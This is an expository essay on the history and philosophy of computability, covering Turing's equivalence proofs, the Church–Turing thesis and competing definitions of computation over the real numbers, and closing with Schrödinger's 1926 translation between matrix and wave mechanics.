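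Turing also wrote each machine's table as a single whole number. State 1 is 31, state 2 is 311 and so on. A blank is 3, the symbol 0 is 32 and the symbol 1 is 322. A move to the right is 5. The first line of his four-state machine (in state 1, on a blank, write 0, move right, go to state 2) is therefore 31 3 32 5 311, or 313325311. With 7 separating the lines, the whole machine becomes a 47-digit number.

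Because the machines can be numbered, a single universal machine can do the work of any other when given that machine's coded table on its tape. The numbering also lets us apply a diagonal argument to the machines, as Church had done with his terms. Turing used one to prove that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will go on printing figures forever. He also showed that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it ever prints a 0. He then wrote, for each machine, a formula of first-order logic that has a proof exactly when the machine at some point prints a 0. A machine that solved the Entscheidungsproblem could therefore determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0, so no machine can solve it.

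### Three proofs in a circle

Turing added an appendix to his paper outlining a proof that his definition agreed with Church's. He gave the full proof the next year, at Princeton. Turing (1937), in *Computability and λ-definability*, divided the work into three claims:

- every λ-definable function is computable by a Turing machine;
- every function that a Turing machine computes is general recursive;
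- every general recursive function is λ-definable.

He proved the first two, and Kleene had already proved the third.

Proving three definitions equivalent pair by pair takes six proofs, because each pair needs one in each direction. Three proofs are enough if they form a circle. Here, every computable function is general recursive, every general recursive function is λ-definable, and every λ-definable function is computable. The other three implications follow by combining two of these. For example, every computable function is λ-definable because it is general recursive. With ten definitions, a circle takes ten proofs and pairwise comparison takes ninety. An eleventh definition needs only two more proofs, one leading into the circle and one leading out of it.

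A λ-term is a string of symbols, and a Turing machine can reduce it by copying and comparing strings. To compute the function defined by a term M at n, the machine writes down M applied to the numeral for n, looks for a part of the form (λx. P) Q, and copies Q into P wherever x occurs, renaming variables where necessary. It repeats this until nothing is left to reduce, then counts the applications in the resulting numeral. Turing had already built tables in 1936 for operations such as copying a marked sequence of symbols, comparing two sequences and erasing every symbol of a given kind.

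Turing found it natural to work with the looser version of the calculus, in which functions may ignore their arguments and a term can have a normal form that some orders of reduction never reach. Let Ω be (λx. x x) (λx. x x), which reduces to itself forever. The term (λx. z) Ω reduces in one step to z, because the function ignores Ω, but a machine that kept reducing Ω would never stop. The machine must therefore follow an order that always finds the normal form if there is one, such as reducing the leftmost possible part first. By Church and Rosser's theorem, it cannot end up with the wrong answer. Every term of Church's stricter version is also a term of the looser one, so the proof covers both. Turing also obtained a new proof that the two versions define the same functions.

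**From machines to equations.** A machine works on a tape and a recursive function works on numbers, so we need to turn each stage of the machine's work into numbers. For the adding machine, for example, let a blank count as the digit 0, the symbol 0 as the digit 1 and the symbol 1 as the digit 2, and read strips of tape as numbers in base 3. Let s be the digit on the scanned square, L the number formed by the squares to its left, and R the number formed by the squares to its right, read backwards so that the square nearest the machine is the units digit. The endless blanks on both sides add nothing to either number. The calculation on the input 1011 is as follows, with the scanned symbol in bold.

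| Steps taken | Tape | L | s | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 1 **1** | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 0 **1** 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 **0** 0 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 **1** 0 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

We can now write the machine's table as arithmetic. When s is 2, the machine writes the symbol 0 and moves left, so the new R is 3R + 1. We divide the old L by 3 to get the new L (the quotient) and the new s (the remainder). In the first step, 23 divided by 3 is 7 with remainder 2, and R goes from 0 to 1. When s is 0 or 1, the new s is 2 and the machine stops.

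A machine with several states needs one more number to record the state. We can pack all the numbers into one by using them as exponents of primes, as Church did with the symbols of a term. Each step is then a simple function of one number, and primitive recursion gives the machine's configuration after t steps. To find the answer, we search for the least t at which the machine has stopped and decode the tape. This has the same form as Kleene's normal form theorem, which uses primitive recursive functions and a single unlimited search. Turing remarked that this half of the proof needed little more than the ideas behind his definition.

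The circle lets us turn any machine into a λ-term by way of arithmetic. Translating the adding machine this way produces a term that represents tapes as numbers and tries t = 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the machine has stopped. The term gives the right answer for every input, but nobody reading it would recognise the way a person adds by carrying ones.

### Post's worker

Emil Post submitted a short paper with almost the same idea in October 1936, some five months after Turing's. The journal's editor noted that Post had written it entirely independently of Turing's article. Post, whose paper Epstein and Carnielli reprint in *Turing and Post on Computability* (1989), imagined a worker moving among an endless row of boxes, each either empty or marked with one stroke. The worker can mark an empty box, erase a mark, move one box to the right or left, and check whether the current box has a mark.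 A numbered list of directions fixes the order of these acts. Post represented the number n by marking the first n boxes to the right of the starting point. In his scheme, these directions add one:

1. Move right, then follow direction 2.
2. If the box has a mark, follow direction 1. If it does not, follow direction 3.
3. Mark the box, then follow direction 4.
4. Stop.

If n is 2, the worker passes two marked boxes, marks the empty third box and stops. The worker's place in the list of instructions corresponds to the machine's internal state.

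Post expected his formulation to be equivalent to general recursiveness but did not prove it. His paper contains no universal machine, but in an account written around 1941 and published only in 1965, he explained that in the early 1920s he had devised a system corresponding to Turing's universal machine. Turing later credited the invention of Turing machines to both Post and himself.

Church defined effective calculability as recursiveness, but Post considered this identification a working hypothesis, though one that Church and his colleagues had already taken well beyond that stage. He planned to devise wider and wider formulations, closer to the way people really work, and to show that each one reduces to the simplest. If this kept succeeding, the hypothesis would, in his view, become a natural law.

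Church had proved that no recursive function solves certain problems. If "effectively calculable" means "recursive" by definition, it follows trivially that these problems have no effective solution, but we learn nothing new about what people can do. Post wanted the identification of effective calculability with recursiveness to be a law because he wanted the results of Gödel and Church to apply to every symbolic logic and every method of solving problems. They apply that widely only if the identification is a true claim about people.

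### The argument from agreement

Kleene later named the claim the Church–Turing thesis. One common argument for it relies on the equivalence proofs, and Gandy called it the "argument by confluence". Church had already used a version of it for his two definitions. We can set it out in four steps:

1. Several people, starting from different ideas, proposed exact definitions of effective calculability.
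2. Their definitions pick out exactly the same functions.
3. If the definitions had missed the informal notion, they would probably have missed it in different ways, so the best explanation of the agreement is that they captured it.
4. Therefore the functions on which they agree are the effectively calculable ones.

Premise 2 is a theorem, and since 1937 logicians have extended it to many more formalisms, including the register machines of the 1960s. Boker and Dershowitz (2022), in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, report that every general-purpose model of computation, including modern programming languages, has turned out to have the same power. This agreement partly reflects how we choose the models. We count a model as general-purpose largely because it can do what a Turing machine can do, which excludes weaker formalisms such as the primitive recursive functions. It is more significant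 that nobody has produced a more powerful formalism that other logicians accept as describing a routine a person could follow.

The first premise is also weaker than it looks. Church, Kleene and Rosser worked together, Gödel gave his definition in lectures at Princeton, and Epstein and Carnielli note that Post worked independently of Turing but not of Church. The early definitions may share an assumption too. Kennedy (2017), in *Gödel's Reception of Turing's Model of Computability*, quotes the logician Wilfried Sieg's view that Gödel, Church, Kleene, Hilbert and Paul Bernays all explained calculability with the same core notion, the calculation of values in a logical system by elementary steps. Sieg adds that none of them gave convincing reasons for the limits they set on those steps.

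The third premise could fail here. The logician Georg Kreisel asked in 1965, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" If people could follow a kind of step that all the definitions leave out, the definitions would agree with each other and all be wrong. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich call the argument weak for this reason, and point out that physicists took much longer to find Newton's mechanics lacking than the seventy years that had passed since Church's proposal.

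The agreement rules out a limitation peculiar to one of the formalisms. If the lambda calculus had been unable to express the predecessor function, as Church once suspected, a comparison with another formalism would have exposed the fault in his notation. The comparison cannot expose an assumption that all the compared formalisms share.

### Separate grounds

Turing's analysis supplies the reasons that the argument from agreement lacks. Shagrir's *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines* sets it out as two premises. The first is that a person following a routine must satisfy conditions of determinacy, boundedness and locality, which are the limits Turing described on observation, states of mind and change. The second is a theorem that a Turing machine can compute anything a person can compute within those limits. Church had to assume that each step of a calculation is recursive, whereas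 Turing derived this from what people can see and remember.

If Turing's analysis is right, it supports his own definition, and the equivalence theorem extends that support to λ-definability and general recursiveness, which would otherwise rest on the examples Kleene had worked through. This argument doesn't need to treat the agreement between the definitions as evidence in itself. Turing thought his own definition "possibly more convincing" than the others, and he had listed a proof of equivalence as one kind of argument for a definition, to be used when the new definition has more intuitive appeal than the old one.

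Turing's argument is informal, and several logicians have tried to replace his description of a person computing with axioms. Sieg's axioms describe a "computor", a person who can recognise only a bounded number of configurations and can change only what they recognise. He proved that a Turing machine can simulate any such computor. Gandy wanted to cover machines too, since a machine can have thousands of parts working at once, unlike a person calculating by hand. In 1980 he stated four axioms for deterministic devices that work in discrete steps, and proved that Turing machines can simulate every device that satisfies them. Shagrir argues that Gandy's axioms don't cover every finite machine.

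Dershowitz and Gurevich started from the idea of an algorithm. Their first three axioms, in outline, are that:

- a computation is a sequence of states, each of which determines the next;
- a state is a mathematical structure, and the algorithm treats structures of the same form alike;
- each step depends on a bounded part of the state.

Their fourth axiom allows an algorithm to start only with plainly computable operations, such as basic arithmetic. Without it, an algorithm could have a built-in operation that solves an algorithmically unsolvable problem. They proved that every algorithm on numbers that satisfies the four axioms computes a recursive function, possibly a partial one, and described this as a proof of Church's thesis.

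Critics answer that a proof from the axioms convinces only someone who already accepts that the axioms describe effective calculation, which is another thesis of the same kind. Defenders reply that every proof starts from something, and that we accept the axioms of set theory in the same spirit. The critics are right that any theorem here depends on an informal judgement, but that judgement is easier to make than the one Church asked of Gödel in 1934, which was to accept that one notation covers everything a person could calculate. With the axioms, we only have to judge whether one step of a routine can depend on an unlimited amount of information.

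The philosopher Saul Kripke gives another argument for the Church–Turing thesis, which treats a computation as a deduction from a set of instructions. If we can write the instructions and steps in first-order logic, then by Gödel's completeness theorem the result has a formal proof, and Turing had shown that a machine can find every such proof. Michael Rabin objected that this is circular, because someone who doubts the thesis might also suspect that there are stronger logics whose proofs a person could check but a Turing machine could not.

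### Why Gödel changed his mind

Gödel, who had doubted both Church's definition and his own, particularly wanted to know whether the thesis was right because it affected how widely his incompleteness theorems applied. The theorems showed that certain formal systems cannot settle every statement of arithmetic. To extend them to all formal systems, he needed to know that a person can check proofs in a formal system only if the checking is recursive. As Shagrir points out, before 1936 one could still imagine a complete system for arithmetic whose proofs a person could check by a non-recursive routine.

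Kennedy quotes a letter to Kreisel in which Gödel said that from 1935 it had begun to seem plausible to him that his results held for all formal systems. He had observed, in work published the following year, that moving to a stronger logical system usually allows more to be proved but doesn't add any new computable functions. Gödel therefore called computability "absolute". "But I was completely convinced only by Turing's paper", he told Kreisel.

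The agreement between formalisms did matter to Gödel. In 1946 he said that Turing's computability was important largely because it did not depend on the formalism chosen, whereas earlier definitions of provability and definability had always been relative to a language. But this independence did not explain why a person's steps could not go beyond the formalism, and it had made the thesis no more than plausible to him.

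Church also thought Turing's definition had an advantage over his own. In a review of Turing's paper, he wrote that one could see immediately, without first proving any theorems, that the definition matched effectiveness in the ordinary sense.

In 1972 Gödel objected that Turing's analysis ignored the fact that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing". A person may have finitely many distinguishable states of mind at any moment, but Gödel thought the number might grow without limit as the person works. Kleene replied that an algorithm is something mathematicians can describe to each other completely before they use it, and nobody can describe in a finite conversation what to do in infinitely many states of mind that haven't developed yet. This seems a good defence of the thesis, which concerns routines, but it doesn't address Gödel's wider question of whether mathematicians can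 do more when they aren't following a routine.

### What the equivalence leaves out

The equivalence theorem covers which functions the formalisms can compute, but not how they compute them or how long they take. Mundici and Sieg (1998), in *Computability theory*, describe the notions of computability as idealised because they set no limits on time or space. To subtract one from 1,000, Kleene's term for the predecessor builds up from the beginning through a thousand triples, while a machine that starts at the end of a row of 1,000 strokes erases one and stops. Some of the difference comes from Church's choice of numerals.

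According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a separate claim about speed, a Turing machine can match any effective method with at most a polynomial slowdown. If the other method takes n steps, the machine might take n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ. Boker and Dershowitz call this claim "more presumptuous", and none of the proofs of the 1930s addresses it.

Two methods can also compute the same function in different ways. To find the largest number that divides both 48 and 36, we could test every number downwards from 36 until we reach 12, which takes 25 trials. Euclid's method divides 48 by 36, which leaves a remainder of 12, and then 36 by 12, which leaves no remainder. Both methods compute the same function, so we cannot use the equivalence theorem to distinguish them. Gurevich wanted a formalism that would distinguish such methods, and he proved that for every algorithm satisfying the first three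 axioms above there is an "abstract state machine" that follows it step by step.

The theorem also covers only functions of whole numbers. Turing had meant his notion to apply more widely, and in 1936 he announced a paper on functions of real numbers that he never wrote.

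## Definitions of computability that did not agree

Turing called a real number computable if a machine could print its decimal expansion. Scientists also need a definition for functions of real numbers, because most of their equations involve continuous quantities such as length and temperature. Mathematicians have since proposed two main definitions, which conflict. Braverman and Cook (2008) note in *Computing over the Reals* that for whole numbers, by contrast, every approach led to the same notion.

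The definitions first differ in how a machine receives a real number as input. A number such as π has infinitely many digits, so nobody can give a machine all of them. In computable analysis, the machine receives approximations. The Blum–Shub–Smale (BSS) model assumes that the machine can hold the whole number at once.

### Working with approximations

Émile Borel described the basic idea in 1912, when he called a number computable if, for every n, we can obtain a fraction within 1/n of it. In 1955 Andrzej Grzegorczyk and Daniel Lacombe independently developed the definition for functions. A function f is computable in this sense if a Turing machine, given any n, can produce a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of f(x). The machine can look up approximations to x, the mth of which is a fraction within 2⁻ᵐ of x, and it must succeed whichever valid approximations it receives.

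To square a number x between 0 and 1, for example, the machine can request approximation number n + 1, called q, and return q². The error is the distance between q and x multiplied by q + x. The distance is less than half of 2⁻ⁿ and q + x is at most 2, so the error is less than 2⁻ⁿ, as required.

The exponential function eˣ is a little harder to compute. It equals the infinite sum 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 + …, and the machine can only add finitely many terms. Braverman and Cook show that, for x between −1 and 1 and n at least 4, adding the first n + 1 terms with x known to within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺⁴⁾ is enough to keep the error below 2⁻ⁿ. For example, if x is 1/3 and n is 4, the machine can compute eˣ to within 1/16 by using a value of x accurate to within 1/256, such as 85/256. The first five terms then give about 1.394, and the true value is about 1.396.

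The step function, which is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others, looks much simpler, but no machine of this kind can compute it. If one could, we could give it the input 0 as the approximations 0, 0, 0 and so on, and ask for the value within 1/4. The true value is 1, so the machine must return something above 3/4. It does so after finitely many steps, having read no further than, say, the mth approximation. But the same m zeros are also valid approximations to the negative number −2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾, so the machine would return the same answer for that number, whose true value is 0.

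*On the Complexity of Real Functions* (Braverman 2018) uses this argument to prove that every function computable in this sense is continuous, so its value cannot jump when the input changes slightly. For the same reason, no machine can always tell whether two real numbers are equal. If they differ, it will eventually detect the difference, but if they are equal, no finite number of digits is enough to confirm it.

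### Working with exact numbers

Blum, Shub and Smale introduced the BSS model in *On a Theory of Computation and Complexity over the Real Numbers* (1989). They treat a real number as a single object, as people do when they write down a numerical method, and not as a string of digits. A machine is a finite flow chart. At a computation node it adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides the numbers in its registers, exactly and in one step. At a branch node it tests whether a number is negative and continues along one of two paths.

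The step function needs one branch. The floor function, which rounds down to a whole number, needs a loop that subtracts 1 until the result would be negative and counts the subtractions. For 3.7, this takes four comparisons and three subtractions. Both functions are discontinuous, so neither is computable in computable analysis.

However, no BSS machine computes eˣ. The machine only does arithmetic, so for all inputs that follow the same path through the chart, the output is one rational function, a ratio of two polynomials. The chart is finite and every completed path has finitely many steps, so we can number the possible paths 1, 2, 3 and so on. A rational function can equal eˣ at only finitely many points, so all the paths together could give the right answer for at most countably many inputs, but there are uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1. The same argument rules out the square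 root.

| Function or test | BSS model | Computable analysis |
|---|---|---|
| x² | computable | computable |
| Step function, floor function | computable | not computable |
| Is x equal to y? | computable | not computable |
| eˣ, square root | not computable | computable |
| Constant function with an uncomputable value | computable | not computable |

The last row matters because a BSS machine can have any real number built in. Let s be the number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth computer program eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever. To decide whether program 3 stops, a machine with s built in multiplies s by 8, rounds down and checks whether the result is odd. If s begins 0.101 in binary, then 8s rounds down to binary 101, which is five, so program 3 stops. A similar calculation works for every program, so the machine solves a problem that no Turing machine can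 solve. As with the rigged encoding of programs, it can do this only because the answers are already in s.

This doesn't contradict the results of the 1930s. When their registers and constants hold only whole numbers, BSS machines compute exactly the recursive functions. The model also has unsolvable problems of its own. Julia sets are intricate shapes that arise from applying a formula to a point over and over. Blum, Shub and Smale proved that most of them are undecidable, meaning that no BSS machine can determine, for every point, whether it belongs to the set. According to *Noncomputable functions in the Blum-Shub-Smale model* (2011), even a machine that can check in a single step whether any number is rational cannot always determine whether its input solves a quadratic equation with rational coefficients.

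### Why neither contains the other

A machine that holds x exactly can compute approximations to it by comparing x with 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, but a machine that receives only approximations cannot recover x exactly, because no finite number of them determines it. This is why the step function is computable in the BSS model but not in computable analysis. The exponential function is not computable in the BSS model because the output must also be exact, whereas computable analysis requires only approximations to any desired precision.

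If this explanation is right, relaxing the output should remove half of the disagreement, and it does. Braverman modified the BSS model by allowing only computable numbers as constants and by accepting any answer within a chosen error ε. The modified machine can compute eˣ. It can also approximate its own input and then do whatever a Turing machine would do with the approximations, so it can compute everything that computable analysis can. It can still compute the step function, which computable analysis cannot, so computable analysis is now the weaker model.

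Braverman then added a limit on running time, because some shapes are easy to test point by point but impossible to draw. One example is a square with a column for each program and a row for each number of steps, with the rows getting thinner towards the bottom edge. A cell is black if its program stops after exactly that many steps. To test a point above the bottom edge, a BSS machine finds its cell and runs the program for that many steps. Drawing the picture requires knowing whether there is any black at the foot of each column, which depends on whether the program ever stops. Requiring a computable limit on the number of steps for each ε excludes this shape. Braverman proved that, for bounded sets, the resulting model agrees exactly with the definition in computable analysis, under which a set is computable if a program can draw it at any magnification. The two still disagree about functions,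 because the step function remains computable in the BSS model after all these changes.

Vasco Brattka and Peter Hertling removed the exact comparisons instead. This makes the model essentially equivalent to computable analysis, but it can no longer compute the step function. *A recursion theoretic foundation of computation over real numbers* (2020) combines the definitions in a model that it describes informally as the smallest one containing both computable analysis and a version of the BSS model without real constants. A larger model containing both establishes how the two are related but does not make them equivalent.

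### Which definition is right

Blum argued in *Computing over the Reals* (2004) that Turing's theory is "fundamentally inadequate" as a foundation for scientific computing because it relies on 0s and 1s. Most methods in that field, including Newton's method for solving equations, are designed for real numbers. In a paper with the same main title, Braverman and Cook answered that the approximation model most accurately describes how people use computers to solve such problems.

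Braverman and Cook's main complaint about the BSS model is that its negative results have little to do with practice. Its theorem that the Mandelbrot set, another well-known fractal, is undecidable seems less important given that the graph of eˣ is undecidable too, though any graphing program can draw it. When they wrote, nobody knew whether a program could draw the Mandelbrot set accurately at every magnification. They point out that, given the Church–Turing thesis, a proof that no program could would mean that the existing programs draw it wrong somewhere.

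Many people who design numerical methods nevertheless use the BSS model, usually without saying so. In *Unrealistic Models for Realistic Computations*, Papayannopoulos quotes the mathematician Henryk Woźniakowski's remark that "only some theoreticians are unhappy with the real number model". Part of the reason is that the model reflects how long arithmetic takes on actual computers. Computers usually store a real number in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits and records separately where the point goes. Multiplying two such numbers takes the same time whatever their size, as in the BSS model, whereas a Turing machine takes longer when there are more digits.

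The choice of model can change which problems count as easy. Linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, can be solved in polynomial time in the approximation model. Braverman and Cook report that nobody knew of a polynomial-time algorithm for it in the BSS model.

Papayannopoulos concludes that the two models suit different questions. Computable analysis is the right extension of Turing's idea if we want to know what a person or machine could calculate in principle. The BSS model is usually more convenient for comparing how much computation different methods will need on ordinary computers. Its results are reliable when rounding errors stay small and the problem is not too sensitive to small changes in the data. Otherwise we need the finer detail of the approximation model. He compares this with the physics of water, which we can treat as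 a continuous fluid for some purposes although it consists of molecules.

One of his examples shows the limits of this convenience. Let f(x) be 1 if x is rational, 0 if x is irrational but x² is rational, and undefined otherwise. A BSS machine can compute f by comparing x and x² with all the fractions in a suitable order. This method is useless on a real computer, because every floating-point number is a fraction and the answer would always be 1.

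This division of labour seems right. The BSS model plausibly describes how numerical analysts think about their methods, but it does not describe what someone could work out by following a routine, because nobody could follow a routine that uses the number s.

### Functions as inputs

Giving a computation a function as input is as hard as giving it a real number, because a function has infinitely many values. Logicians classify computations on functions by type. Numbers have type 0, functions from numbers to numbers have type 1, and rules that turn a type 1 function into a number have type 2. For example, the rule that takes f to f(0) + f(1) has type 2. Type 3 rules act on type 2 rules, and so on.

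We could give a machine a program that computes f, or we could let it look up values of f one at a time. *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion* (2016) sets out a theorem that the two methods give the same result when the inputs and outputs are partial recursive functions. A rule that works on programs, and treats two programs for the same function alike, needs only finitely many values of f to find any one value of its result, even though a program is a finite text that might reveal more than any finite list of values.

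Definitions of computability no longer all agree at higher types. The best-known definition at these types is Kleene's, which has nine clauses, S1 to S9. According to *Exploring the abyss in Kleene's computability theory* (2023), the first eight give only a kind of primitive recursion, and S9 postulates the recursion theorem. Critics called this ad hoc, though the definition later gained general acceptance.

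Kleene's definition and a natural alternative differ on whether the fan functional is computable. *On some computational properties of open sets* (2024) credits this functional to Kreisel, while others credit it to William Tait. Its input is a type 2 rule F that takes an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s to a number and always needs only finitely many terms of the sequence. A theorem of topology guarantees that there is a number N such that the first N terms are enough for every sequence, and the fan functional returns the smallest such N. For example, if F returns the second term when the first is 0, and the fifth term otherwise, the fan functional returns 5.

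Suppose a table lists, for each finite string of 0s and 1s, either the value of F on all sequences that begin with that string or a note that F needs more terms. We can check the strings of length 0, 1, 2 and so on until every string of some length has a value. The search always ends, and we can compute the smallest N from those values. So the fan functional is computable when F is given as a table.

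The fan functional is not computable under S1 to S9, because a routine can only evaluate F at particular sequences that it specifies. In the simplest case, the routine evaluates F at finitely many fixed sequences, gets 0 each time, and outputs N. Some string longer than N is not the start of any of those sequences. A rule that returns 1 on sequences beginning with that string and 0 on all others would have given the same values at those sequences, but it depends on more than the first N terms. Kleene's routines can also evaluate F at sequences that depend on F itself, so the full proof is harder. The fan functional becomes computable if we add an operation that determines whether a type 1 function ever takes the value 0.

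### Why whole numbers caused no such trouble

A person can write the number twelve in full as 12, as 1100 in binary or as twelve strokes, and can convert any of these into the others by a routine. Machines that use different notations therefore start from the same information. Boker and Dershowitz cite a theorem that, for any countable domain with enough structure, the choice among structure-preserving encodings cannot affect which functions count as computable. Rescorla (2016), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts Church's thesis but argues that Turing's work does not fully analyse computability, because the encoding of numbers as symbols must itself be computable.

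Which functions on the real numbers are computable depends even on how the numbers are approximated. Suppose a machine receives x as decimal digits and must print the digits of 3x. If the input begins 0.333, the machine cannot safely print the first digit, because the answer will be more than 1 if a 4 comes next and less than 1 if a 2 comes next. If the 3s never stop, the machine waits forever. Multiplying by 3 is easy when the approximations are fractions, as in computable analysis.

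The definitions agree again once people settle how the inputs are given. Papayannopoulos notes that computable functions are continuous in every version of computable analysis, whether it uses Turing machines, recursive functions or topology. BSS machines are equivalent to the real RAM, a model developed independently. A newer model, described in *Exploring the abyss in Kleene's computability theory*, captures S1 to S9 exactly for functionals that always have a value.

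*Theses for Computation and Recursion on Concrete and Abstract Structures* concludes that the Church–Turing thesis must be restricted to finite arrangements of symbols, and that no comparable thesis for more abstract objects is in sight. Turing's argument from the limits of a human calculator depended on this restriction. A human calculator cannot take in an exact real number, so an idealised machine that can do so needs a different justification.

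## Schrödinger's translation between wave and matrix mechanics, 1926

Definitions of computability that agreed for whole numbers stopped agreeing when mathematicians extended them to continuous quantities. Matrix mechanics used discrete arrays and wave mechanics used continuous waves, but they gave the same energies. The mathematician van der Waerden (1973) writes in *From Matrix Mechanics and Wave Mechanics to Unified Quantum Mechanics* that they were separate theories at the beginning of March 1926 and had merged into one by the end of April.

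### Matrix mechanics

In Niels Bohr's 1913 model, an atom can exist only in certain stationary states, each with a fixed energy. It emits light when it jumps to a lower-energy state, and the frequency of the light is the energy difference divided by Planck's constant. Physicists could measure the frequency and brightness of the light, but no experiment showed the electron's orbit. In 1925 Heisenberg therefore built a theory that used only transitions between states.

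Heisenberg replaced the electron's position with a set of numbers qₘₙ, one for each pair of states m and n (Weinstein 2025, *From Heisenberg and Schrödinger to the P vs. NP Problem*). Each number oscillates at the frequency of the spectral line for that transition, and the square of its size is proportional to the line's brightness.

Mechanics also needs products, such as the q² in the energy of a spring. The frequency for going from m to n is the sum of the frequencies for going from m to k and from k to n, whatever state k is. Heisenberg therefore multiplied two arrays by summing over all the intermediate states:

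(xy)ₘₙ = xₘ₀y₀ₙ + xₘ₁y₁ₙ + xₘ₂y₂ₙ + …

Born recognised this as the rule for multiplying matrices, under which xy and yx are usually different. Born and Jordan (1925) used the older quantum rules to show that every diagonal entry of qp − pq is iħ, and postulated that all the other entries are zero. Together these give the canonical commutation relation, qp − pq = iħ, where the right-hand side is iħ times the identity matrix. They kept the classical equations of motion but replaced the numbers with matrices.

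The energy of a system is a formula in p and q, so it becomes a matrix too, called H. An entry Hₘₙ off the diagonal would oscillate at the frequency for m and n, but the energy of an isolated atom is constant, so these entries must be zero. Solving a problem in matrix mechanics therefore meant finding matrices q and p that satisfy the commutation relation and make H diagonal. The diagonal entries of H are the energies of the states.

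Making H diagonal was hard. Born, Heisenberg and Jordan had a general method, but the historians of physics Blum and Jähnert know of only one concrete problem to which anyone applied it (*Quantum mechanics, radiation, and the equivalence proof*, 2024). For the hydrogen atom, Wolfgang Pauli instead used quantities that stay constant during the motion, such as angular momentum. He obtained the energy levels, but his equations no longer contained the position matrix, so they could not give the brightness of the spectral lines.

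### Wave mechanics

Louis de Broglie had suggested in 1924 that particles such as electrons have waves associated with them. Schrödinger found an equation for these waves and published it in the first of four papers that he wrote between January and June 1926. For a particle of mass m moving along a line with potential energy V(x), it is

−(ħ²/2m) φ″ + V(x) φ = E φ.

Here φ is the wave function, φ″ is its second derivative, which measures how its graph bends, and E is the energy. The equation has solutions for every E, but a bound particle's wave must fade away at large distances, and this happens only for certain energies.

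The harmonic oscillator, a particle on a spring, shows why. In units where ħ, the mass and the stiffness of the spring are all 1, V is x²/2 and the equation becomes

φ″ = (x² − 2E) φ.

Suppose E = 0. Then φ″ = x²φ, so the graph bends away from the axis everywhere. A wave that fades on both sides must have a hump somewhere, and at a hump the graph bends towards the axis, so no such wave exists. When E = 1/2, the graph bends towards the axis between x = −1 and x = 1, and away from it elsewhere. The solution e^(−x²/2) fades on both sides. If E is slightly larger, the hump bends too much, and the graph crosses the axis and runs off to infinity on the other side. The next energies that allow a wave to fade on both sides are 3/2, 5/2 and so on. Physicists call these energies the eigenvalues of the equation, and the corresponding waves its eigenfunctions.

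Schrödinger found the energy levels of hydrogen in the same way. Boffi (2008), in *The Rise of Quantum Mechanics*, calls this much more direct than Pauli's complicated matrix calculation.

Wave and matrix mechanics agreed even where they departed from the older quantum theory. The older rules gave the oscillator energies of 0, 1, 2 and so on, in units of Planck's constant times its frequency, while both new theories gave 1/2, 3/2, 5/2 and so on. Schrödinger found it "very strange" that theories with such different starting points and mathematics should match.

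### Why finite matrices fail

A translation between the theories must produce infinitely large matrices, because no finite ones satisfy the commutation relation. Take any two matrices with two rows and two columns:

- q has the rows (a, b) and (c, d);
- p has the rows (e, f) and (g, h).

The top-left entry of qp is ae + bg and that of pq is ea + fc, so the top-left entry of qp − pq is bg − cf. The same calculation for the bottom-right entry gives cf − bg. The two entries always add up to zero, but the commutation relation requires both to be iħ.

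The argument works for any finite size. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace of qp is the sum of all the products qₘₖpₖₘ, and the trace of pq is the sum of the same products in a different order, so the trace of qp − pq is zero. But if the matrices have N rows, the trace of iħ times the identity matrix is Niħ, which is not zero, so the two matrices cannot be equal.

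With infinitely many rows, the sums along the diagonal may not be finite, so we can't rearrange the terms and the argument fails. Matrix mechanics therefore needs infinitely many states, even for a single particle on a line.

### Schrödinger's construction

Schrödinger turned position and momentum into operators, which are rules that take one function to another. The operator q multiplies a function by x, and p takes its derivative and multiplies by −iħ. Putting these into the classical formula for energy, p²/2m + V(q), gives an operator H. Applying p twice gives −ħ²φ″, so Hφ is the left-hand side of his wave equation, which can be written Hφ = Eφ.

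These operators satisfy the commutation relation. For example, let f(x) = x²:

- p takes f to −2iħx, and q takes this to −2iħx², so qp f = −2iħx²;
- q takes f to x³, and p takes this to −3iħx², so pq f = −3iħx².

The difference is iħx², which is iħ times f. The same holds for any other function, because the product rule gives the derivative of xf as f + xf′. Subtraction cancels the xf′ terms and leaves iħ times f.

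To turn operators into matrices, Schrödinger needed a set of functions φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on to play the part of coordinate axes. The integral of φₘφₙ must be 0 if m and n are different, and 1 if they are the same. It must also be possible to write any reasonable function as a sum of multiples of them. The multiple of φₘ in a function f is then the integral of φₘ f, just as the horizontal coordinate of an arrow measures how far the arrow goes in that direction. (If the functions have complex values, we take the complex conjugate of φₘ first.)

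The matrix of an operator F has the entries

Fₘₙ = ∫ φₘ (F φₙ) dx.

We apply F to φₙ and find how much of φₘ the result contains. *A brief history of the mathematical equivalence between the two quantum mechanics* (Madrid Casado, 2008) quotes Schrödinger's own statement of this procedure, which uses the same row function, column function and integral.

The matrices also have to multiply correctly. To find the matrix of FG, we first apply G to φₙ, which gives

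G φₙ = G₀ₙφ₀ + G₁ₙφ₁ + G₂ₙφ₂ + …

If we then apply F and find how much of φₘ the result contains, we get

Fₘ₀G₀ₙ + Fₘ₁G₁ₙ + Fₘ₂G₂ₙ + …

This is Heisenberg's rule, with his sum over intermediate states now a sum over the axes. Since the operators satisfy the commutation relation and the matrices multiply as the operators do, the matrices satisfy it too. So far, any suitable set of functions will work, whatever forces act on the particle.

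Schrödinger brought in the forces by choosing the eigenfunctions of the wave equation as the axes. For these functions Hφₙ = Eₙφₙ, so Hₘₙ, which is Eₙ times the integral of φₘφₙ, equals Eₙ when m = n and 0 otherwise. The energy matrix is therefore diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the energies the wave equation allows. Solving the wave equation thus also solves the diagonalization problem that Born, Heisenberg and Jordan found so hard.

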